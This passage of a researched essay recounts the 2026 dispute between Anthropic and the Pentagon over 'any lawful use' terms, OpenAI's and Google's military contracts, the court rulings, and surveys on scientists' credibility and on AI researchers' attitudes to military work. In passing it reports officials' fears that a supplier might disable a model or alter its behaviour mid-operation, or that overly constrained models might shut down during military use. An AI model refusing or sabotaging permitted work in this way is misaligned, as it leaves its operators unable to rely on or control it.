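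Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other its product as essential. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the armed forces from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within a week, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had begun removing Claude or cutting off access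 to it.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He had just written the memorandum justifying the designation, in which he called Anthropic a "hostile party".

### Who should decide what is lawful

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. The Pentagon's best evidence was Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He recalled Anthropic's leaders saying that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, an executive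 in San Francisco might have had to approve an urgent military decision. Anthropic could reply that it was offering to relax a rule the Pentagon had worked under for two years.

A supplier that turns down a job does not usually have a veto over it, though, because the customer can go elsewhere. Hegseth himself had said he had plenty of other vendors, and Amodei accepted that the department could choose one. The charge of a veto would have been stronger if all the leading companies had insisted on the same limits, which was plausible because OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's two exceptions.

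Amodei responded to the word "lawful" by saying that the law had not caught up with the technology. American officials can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and nobody could combine millions of them by hand, but AI can assemble them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". Legal experts who spoke to Nolan agreed that buying such data and feeding them to AI is currently legal and in practice amounts to mass surveillance.

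Defenders of the clause can answer that Congress should close this gap by statute rather than leave it to private contracts. They are right that a statute would be better, since Anthropic's terms would not bind its competitors. But Congress had not closed the gap, so the company still had to decide whether to supply a tool that could be used to exploit it.

A company that signs an "any lawful use" clause agrees in advance to uses that nobody has yet described, under laws that may change, even though the clause, like the tool argument, seems to leave politics to the customer. Koster had made much the same point in 1970 about universities that took weapons contracts. Refusing the clause was no more neutral, since Amodei wrote that he wanted AI to help defeat "autocratic adversaries" and that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the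 Chinese Communist Party.

The government also claimed to be apolitical. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, suspended access to Claude under an order in which the president called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". The agency said it was "rejecting attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security".

### OpenAI's agreement

Sam Altman announced OpenAI's own agreement for classified work on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's expulsion. He said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Tech Policy Press found this perplexing, because Anthropic's talks had collapsed over what seemed to be the same demands.

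OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract that partly explain the difference. The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", but the models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control. This wording gives the Pentagon what it wanted, because the limit applies only where another rule already requires human control. OpenAI said the contract fixed the relevant laws and policies as they stood, so later changes would not loosen the limits. In the quoted parts, though, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is cited with the date of a particular version.

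OpenAI relied more on technology than on wording. It would run the models only in the cloud, which it said ruled out fully autonomous weapons because these need a model on the device. It would also keep control of its safety filters and have its engineers, with security clearances, involved in the work. These terms seem inconsistent with the case against Anthropic. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war, but Anthropic had no access to models it had delivered. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted a supplier with far more power to interfere than Anthropic had.

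Critics doubted that the protections would hold. The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect proof that they would, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best". Some OpenAI employees objected, and customers organized boycotts of ChatGPT. Altman apologized for the deal, which had been "sloppy and opportunistic" in the words Nolan quotes, and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

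On 2 March OpenAI published additional terms under which the system "shall not be intentionally used" to spy on Americans at home. The ban covers the use of personal data bought from commercial sources, the practice Amodei had described. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement. The word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that officials call incidental, but the new terms were still a real improvement.

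Michael dated his memorandum on Anthropic the same day. He listed among the risks that the company wanted terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". If buying Americans' data in bulk is legal, the Pentagon had just accepted such a constraint from OpenAI. OpenAI reported that officials already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, so they could answer that the new terms only restated the law as they understood it. In that case, they could have given Anthropic the same assurance without conceding much.

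### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, a federal district court in California and the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington, because Hegseth had used two laws. The law at issue in California defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system.

The California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models, and was arguing that it could no longer trust the company. Lin found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

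The D.C. Circuit disagreed about the motive, saying that the "impetus" for the designation was Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses (quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In April the court declined to suspend the designation before it, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement in wartime (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The Pentagon reviewed the designation and reaffirmed it in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

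On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk to national security.

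Both courts had some evidence for their accounts of the motive. Hegseth had tied his deadline to the contract terms and had not asked Anthropic to keep quiet, which supports the D.C. Circuit's account. But officials had accepted the same two limits for years without calling them a risk, which supports Lin's. Her account also explains better than a dispute over terms why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

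The cases also gave each side a reason to describe the refusal differently. The government's lawyers told Lin that "no speech or expressive conduct" was involved, although Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "ideology". Anthropic had presented its limits to Michael as technical advice, but in court it benefited from calling them an expression of its values. The workers Google dismissed in 2024 had the opposite incentive, to present their objections as complaints about working conditions, which labour law protects.

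On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree, since it had reversed three rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling against the wider ban stands.

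### xAI, Google and what the terms bind the government to

Elon Musk's company xAI also accepted the Pentagon's wording, and Nolan reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had done the same by early May. Google agreed in late April to let the armed forces use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". It had removed its pledge not to build weapons the year before, so no published rule prevented the agreement.

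The table compares the terms. The OpenAI column is based on the company's extracts and explanations, and the Google column is based on Nolan's reporting, including interpretations by legal experts and a Google researcher.

| Subject | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | All lawful purposes | Any lawful purpose |
| Domestic surveillance | "Shall not be intentionally used" for it, including with bought personal data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance |
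| Autonomous weapons | No independent control where law or Pentagon policy requires a human | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety filters | OpenAI controls them | Google must adjust them at the government's request |
| Disputed uses | OpenAI can end the contract over a violation | Google has no veto |

Experts told Nolan that Google's contract puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon because it says "should not" instead of "shall not". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of mass surveillance, and that Google's did not. He added that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that prevented a lawful use. This goes beyond the tool argument, since the supplier must also adapt the tool. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future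 of Intelligence called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

### What the researchers did

Employees of other AI companies supported Anthropic. In the California case, 38 people who worked on AI at major companies filed a brief warning that the government's actions would chill "professional debate" about the technology's risks. In the D.C. Circuit, employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs "in their personal capacities", according to the docket, helping a competitor without committing their employers. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the designation, so its managers and staff agreed on that question. The docket lists only one outside brief supporting the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

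The employees had less success with their own companies' contracts. When news of Google's likely deal leaked, nearly 600 employees signed an open letter opposing it. A Google DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously said the number had reached about 1,000 by early May. Alexander Turner, who later left the company, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called its terms "Shameful". At least one senior OpenAI employee resigned over the company's Pentagon agreement.

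The anonymous researcher did not think current models could run a weapon directly, because they were too slow and too large to fit in a drone. He objected to the precedent, since companies that handed over today's models with few conditions would struggle to ask for stricter conditions later. He also said that staff had taken pride in "doing AI for good", and that his work to improve the models might now help harm people.

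Google answered with a memo telling staff that it "proudly" worked with the armed forces and would continue to do so. It did not change the agreement.

### Why the pressure changed less than in 2018

Current and former staff who spoke to Nolan attributed the difference from the Maven protest to layoffs, automation and the closing of internal forums. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the 2026 deal because managers had never announced it. He thought the company hoped that people had used up their anger on OpenAI.

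These explanations are plausible but seem incomplete. Thousands of Google employees signed the layoff petition in July, so they could still organize when their jobs were at stake. OpenAI hired from the same labour market, and its employees did not obviously have more bargaining power than Google's, yet it changed its contract within days. Its deal had drawn far more attention from the press and customers. The public backlash in 2018 had also strongly influenced Google's managers, so publicity may explain more than the job market does.

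Google also had more to lose by refusing than it had in 2018. It had been able to end that dispute by dropping a single project, Maven, without deciding whether to work with the armed forces at all, and it lost one contract and some goodwill. In 2026 the employees were asking it to reject a clause that the Pentagon demanded from every AI supplier, two months after Anthropic had lost its federal customers for rejecting it. Lin had suspended those measures by the time Google signed, but the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the other designation. Google could also point out that its main competitors had already accepted the clause.

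### Customers and recruits

Anthropic's losses are the best documented, though mostly by its own evidence. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic forecast that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026, if the full measures took effect. As a plaintiff, it had a reason to show harm, and Lin's injunction prevented the full measures from taking effect.

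Anthropic was more reassuring in public. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers on 5 March that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. His claim is compatible with the forecast because he was describing only the narrow formal letter, while the forecast also covered Hegseth's broader ban. Still, he was trying to calm customers, while the company's lawyers were trying to show damage. In the same statement he apologized for the tone of a leaked message to staff, in which he had blamed the company's treatment partly on its failure to support Trump and called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

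The effects at OpenAI and Google are much harder to measure. Nolan reports the ChatGPT boycotts but not how many subscribers left, and the few known resignations don't show who decided not to apply. The company that refused the clause lost contracts as a result and may also have gained recruits, but the court record covers only its customers and investors.

The government remained interested in Anthropic's products. In April the company briefed officials on its Mythos model, and Amodei held talks at the White House that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". Around the same time, news outlets reported that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, had begun using the model.

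## What surveys and experiments show about credibility and recruitment

Winton Solberg in 1970 and Boaz Barak in 2025 both expected academics who took political sides to lose the public's trust. We can't tell from the disputes over Vietnam, missile defence and the Pentagon's AI contracts whether they were right, because nobody knows what the public would have thought if the researchers had kept quiet. Experimenters can make that comparison on a small scale by showing people one of several versions of the same scientist or journal, chosen at random, and asking how much they trust it. Most of this research concerns climate scientists, and very little concerns AI.

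### Advocating a policy

John Kotcher of George Mason University had spent four years as a communications officer at the National Academy of Sciences, where he heard scientists worry about their credibility, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. In the summer of 2014, he and his colleagues designed an experiment to test whether advocacy harms scientists' credibility, which they published in 2017. According to one of them, writing in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, more than 1,200 American adults read the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The posts represented six levels of advocacy.

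Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reported that Wilson kept his credibility when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or recommended one particular measure. Readers trusted him less only when he called for new nuclear power plants. The other five posts did not harm his colleagues' credibility either, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*.

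The nuclear exception suggests that readers reacted more to the policy than to a scientist's advocacy. Many people who worry about climate change dislike nuclear power, so Wilson may have annoyed the readers most inclined to trust him. But one Facebook post by a stranger is a milder test than a real campaign, in which scientists advocate a bill for months while opponents question their motives, as happened to supporters of SB 1047.

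*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reviews another experiment that comes closer to a legislative campaign. Climate scientists who wrote opinion articles suggesting education campaigns were seen as more credible than scientists who only provided information. This advantage disappeared when the articles also recommended regulations and mandates.

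### Endorsing a candidate

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how this could affect the journal's reputation. In July and August 2021 he recruited 4,260 Americans online and asked whether they preferred Biden or Donald Trump. Half of them then read a summary of the endorsement, which criticized Trump's handling of the pandemic. The others read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang analysed the answers of the 3,885 people who preferred one of the two candidates.

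The endorsement reduced Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) and their trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. These are large effects for a short message. Biden supporters' trust that it was well informed rose by 0.11 and their trust that it was unbiased by 0.05, the latter too small an increase to distinguish from chance. The gap between the two camps on whether *Nature* was well informed grew from 0.39 to 1.35 standard deviations.

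Zhang also measured behavior by offering participants articles from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news websites on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, so they had a practical reason to want the information. Among Trump supporters, 37 percent of those who had read about the design asked for the *Nature* article, compared with about 23 percent of those who had read about the endorsement.

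The message about *Nature*'s endorsement did not measurably change opinions of Biden or Trump, but it lowered Trump supporters' trust in scientists in general by about 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin's *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (2024) reproduced nearly all of Zhang's figures and confirmed the damage to trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence that trust in other scientists fell.

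Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement by *Nature* very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure the journal had made one. Zhang takes this as a sign that readers learned something new about the journal and were not just reacting to a reminder of politics. If so, an institution known for neutrality would lose more trust by taking sides than one already seen as partisan.

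*The Nature endorsement and the value-free ideal* (2023) considers whether Zhang's results give journal editors a reason to stay neutral based only on consequences, and questions how far the results generalize. Zhang also cautions that his experiment shows the endorsement could damage trust, not that it did so in 2020, when most people never heard about it from a researcher. He measured the effect only once, so nobody knows how long it lasts, and he doubts that an endorsement by a less famous journal would affect the reputation of science as a whole.

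Zhang explains the difference between his results and Kotcher's using Simon Donner's scale of advocacy, which ranks telling people how to vote as stronger advocacy than supporting a policy. A simpler explanation is that an endorsement shows people which party the speaker supports. About half the country opposes a presidential candidate, whereas a climate policy can have supporters in both parties. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Kotcher's speaker was an unknown individual in 2014, and Zhang's was a famous journal during a pandemic. Zhang suggested a cleaner test that would repeat the journal's criticism of Trump without the endorsement.

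### Political posts and protests

Individual scientists rarely issue formal endorsements, but many post about politics. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, used language models to classify the posts of 97,737 American academics on Twitter from 2016 to 2022. They found that 44 percent had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7 percent of other American users.

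They then asked 1,704 Americans to rate five invented scientists for credibility on a scale from 0 to 10. Each profile included a short Twitter biography and a real tweet, which together signalled a political position. The table shows the percentage difference in credibility between each political profile and the neutral one.

| Scientist's profile | All respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
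| Strong Democrat | −11 | about the same | −26 |
| Moderate Democrat | −7 | about the same | −16 |
| Moderate Republican | −9 | −18 | +3 |
| Strong Republican | −39 | −60 | −12 |

Neutral scientists did best on average, but neither party's supporters preferred them by much to a moderate scientist on their own side. The advantage of neutrality comes mostly from people who would be offended by a scientist's politics.

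The large penalty for strong Republicans depends on which tweets the researchers chose, so it is not a clean measure of prejudice. A separate group of 98 people confirmed that the profiles conveyed the intended politics, but some tweets may still have been more provocative than others. The design also draws attention to politics, since respondents who know only a few facts about a scientist will give the tweet a lot of weight. The researchers repeated the experiment with 2,000 new respondents and got nearly the same results. They also ran it with 135 journalists, most of them liberal, who rated a strong Republican 33 percent less credible than a neutral scientist and a strong Democrat 5 percent less credible.

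Alabrese and her co-authors also found that scientists who tweeted about a subject in their own discipline were seen as no more credible than those who tweeted outside it, although they had not designed the experiment to test this. In a further task about economists, Republicans gave less credibility to those who merely shared research with politically unwelcome implications, even when nothing indicated the economist's party. The 128 scientists the team surveyed considered it more acceptable to speak within one's expertise than outside it, which is close to Peter Denning's rule for the ACM. That rule may be a good one, but the public did not seem to find people more credible for following it.

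The newest experiments are about protest. In July 2024, Thürmer and his colleagues showed 491 Americans two profiles of environmental scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and the other gave public lectures and interviews. People thought the activist slightly less competent (by about 0.15 standard deviations) and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. The second scientist also told readers, "I convey my findings as a neutral expert," so part of the difference may be a small benefit from professing neutrality.

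In September 2025 Thürmer and colleagues compared how 636 participants judged a scientist arrested for trying to block freight trains and one who taught classes and organized lectures. Participants rated the arrested scientist less competent and more hypocritical, and trusted that scientist's whole field less. The researchers call these effects "small but reliable". Because every participant saw both scientists, the contrast was more obvious than it would be outside an experiment.

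These studies measure only public opinion. *Advocacy*, an interview study of 47 climate scientists, points out that scientists also fear losing credibility with their colleagues, who are better placed to judge whether research is objective. A computer scientist who depends on peer review may care more about colleagues' opinions than the public's.

### The same average, a divided audience

Suppose an AI researcher speaks to an audience that is half Democrats and half Republicans, and 60 percent of each party trust her. She then endorses a Democrat, and trust rises to 75 percent among Democrats and falls to 45 percent among Republicans. Average trust is still 60 percent, so a poll that reported only the average would show no change, even though a 30-point gap has opened between the parties.

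This may help her if she is raising money from sympathetic donors. But if she is asking Congress for a law that needs votes from both parties, she has lost the trust of most Republicans and gained little, because most Democrats already trusted her.

Something similar happened in 2017, when thousands of scientists joined the March for Science. Surveys just before and after the rallies found that liberals' attitudes towards scientists had improved and conservatives' had worsened. The shifts in Zhang's experiment were less balanced, with Trump supporters losing far more trust than Biden supporters gained. His estimates imply that average trust in *Nature* being well informed would fall by about 0.37 standard deviations in an audience split equally between the two groups.

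Over the long term, trust in science also seems to have split along political lines more than it has collapsed. *Political polarization of trust in science* (2026) argues that the changes since the pandemic continue an older pattern of the two political sides moving apart. According to Nature's *The surprising truth about trust in science* (2026), a survey in 28 countries found in 2025 that 76 percent of people trusted scientists, about the same share as trusted teachers and well above the 49 percent who trusted government leaders.

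People also disagree about whether scientists should take part in politics. In a survey that Thürmer and his colleagues cite, 51 percent of Americans agreed that scientists should take an active role in public policy debates, with 67 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans agreeing. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, which covers 71,922 people, reports that most people in most countries want scientists to be more involved in policymaking.

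### What carries over to AI

Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general in a national panel from 2023 to 2025 (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025, *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*). The main reason was that people thought AI scientists' work was having unintended consequences. Political ideology and choice of media predicted people's views of climate science and of science in general much better than their views of AI.

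Other research on trust in different occupations fits this pattern. Liberals and conservatives differ most in their trust of climate and medical scientists, while conservatives seem to view computer scientists relatively favorably.

AI researchers therefore start with less partisan hostility than climate scientists, which might let them advocate policies at least as safely as Dave Wilson did. It also means they have more to lose if they become identified with one party. Both conclusions are extrapolations. Walter's data end in 2025. Since then, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the tens of millions of dollars AI super PACs spent on the midterm elections may have pushed the parties apart.

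The findings on political posts are the easiest to apply to AI researchers, because the scientists' field made no significant difference in that experiment and some of the fictional scientists worked in science and engineering. The *Nature* result is harder to apply because most voters have never heard of NeurIPS. If the conference endorsed a candidate, the effect on public trust would probably be small, although legislators of the other party would remember it. The result still supports the AI safety groups' policy of working with both parties, since they need votes from both.

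None of these experiments tested scientists who work for a company that profits from the subject. That is probably the biggest gap for AI, because many of its best-known researchers have such an employer. *There is not one public* reviews research suggesting that people support scientists' influence on policy more when they think the scientists are motivated by the public interest. That finding fits Geoffrey Hinton's and Miles Brundage's decisions to leave their companies before speaking freely, but it does not show how much credibility they gained.

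The evidence on trust in the companies and the government is older. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults with their own 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. (The lead author, Baobao Zhang, is not the Zhang who studied *Nature*.) Respondents rated how much they trusted institutions to shape AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). The public gave the US military 1.56, while researchers working in the United States gave it 0.73. The public gave the United Nations 1.06, while researchers as a whole gave it 1.74. Both groups trusted Facebook less than any other American technology company.

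These averages cover the whole public and predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to how Republicans and Democrats now see AI companies or the government's handling of AI. But they suggest that when a company refuses military work on principle, its researchers may admire the decision more than the public does.

### Military work and recruitment

Google employees warned in 2018 that Project Maven would make it harder for the company to hire. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the kind of people Google would have been hiring, researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Of the 3,030 researchers they contacted, 524 answered at least part of the survey. Of those, 59 percent supported Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract and 9 percent opposed it.

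The surveyed researchers' views on military work depended heavily on the kind of work. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 percent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 percent for military logistics. If their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly.

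People often threaten to quit and then stay. Few left Google over Maven, although that project did not involve autonomous weapons. The survey also over-represents academics, who risk less by saying they would leave a company. Still, 31 percent is high enough that a laboratory planning to build such weapons would have had reason to worry about keeping its staff.

A survey of people in industry found milder views. Aiken, Kagan and Page, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, reported the results in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020), whose title quotes respondents. Between March and May 2020 they emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies and received 160 responses. Thirty-eight percent felt positive about working on AI projects for the Defense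 Department, nearly 40 percent neutral, and less than a quarter negative. CSET later emphasized that only 7 percent felt extremely negative.

Aiken and her colleagues also ran an experiment in which they described a contract that respondents' employers might bid for. Of the 21 people who read about a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 18 (86 percent) were willing to work on it. Of the 19 who read about a project to give American soldiers augmented reality headsets for the battlefield, 8 (42 percent) were. The groups were too small for these percentages to be precise, but the difference between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant.

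The respondents' main reservation was about how the Defense Department would use their work. The factor they most often said would make them more willing was a global benefit such as humanitarian relief, followed by a guarantee that the money would pay only for basic research. That guarantee would have appealed to John McCarthy and Edward Feigenbaum in the 1960s, although the history of ARPA's funding suggests that "basic" describes the researcher's purpose better than the sponsor's. Two thirds of those who answered had not heard of the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020, and over half said the principles made no difference to their willingness.

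The obvious weakness of this survey is its response rate of 4 percent. Respondents resembled the industry in location and employer size, but people's views of the Pentagon may have affected whether they replied to an email about it. Respondents who had worked on defence projects were more positive about them, perhaps because experience reassured them or because people who disliked the idea had never taken such jobs.

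A larger survey by the RAND Corporation, a research organization with close ties to the US armed forces, came to similar conclusions. Between December 2020 and April 2021 it reached 1,178 software engineers at defence contractors and Silicon Valley companies, and graduates of leading computer science departments. ExecutiveGov (2022) reports that at least a third of respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the two surveys and concludes that most technology workers were willing to work on Defense Department projects, depending on the use.

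All these surveys on military AI are more than five years old. They predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Google's decision to drop its ban on weapons, and the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" clauses. Those events could have moved opinion either way, since the war gave some engineers a reason to want stronger Western armed forces, and the clauses gave others a reason to distrust the Pentagon.

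The open letters of 2026 include only people who object, so they can't show how many others would welcome the work. When Aiken and her colleagues asked respondents what they would do if their employer bid for one of the military contracts, 36 percent said they would ask to join the project and 20 percent said they would avoid it. A company that takes military work may attract some recruits and drive others away, so the number of applicants could stay the same while their politics change.
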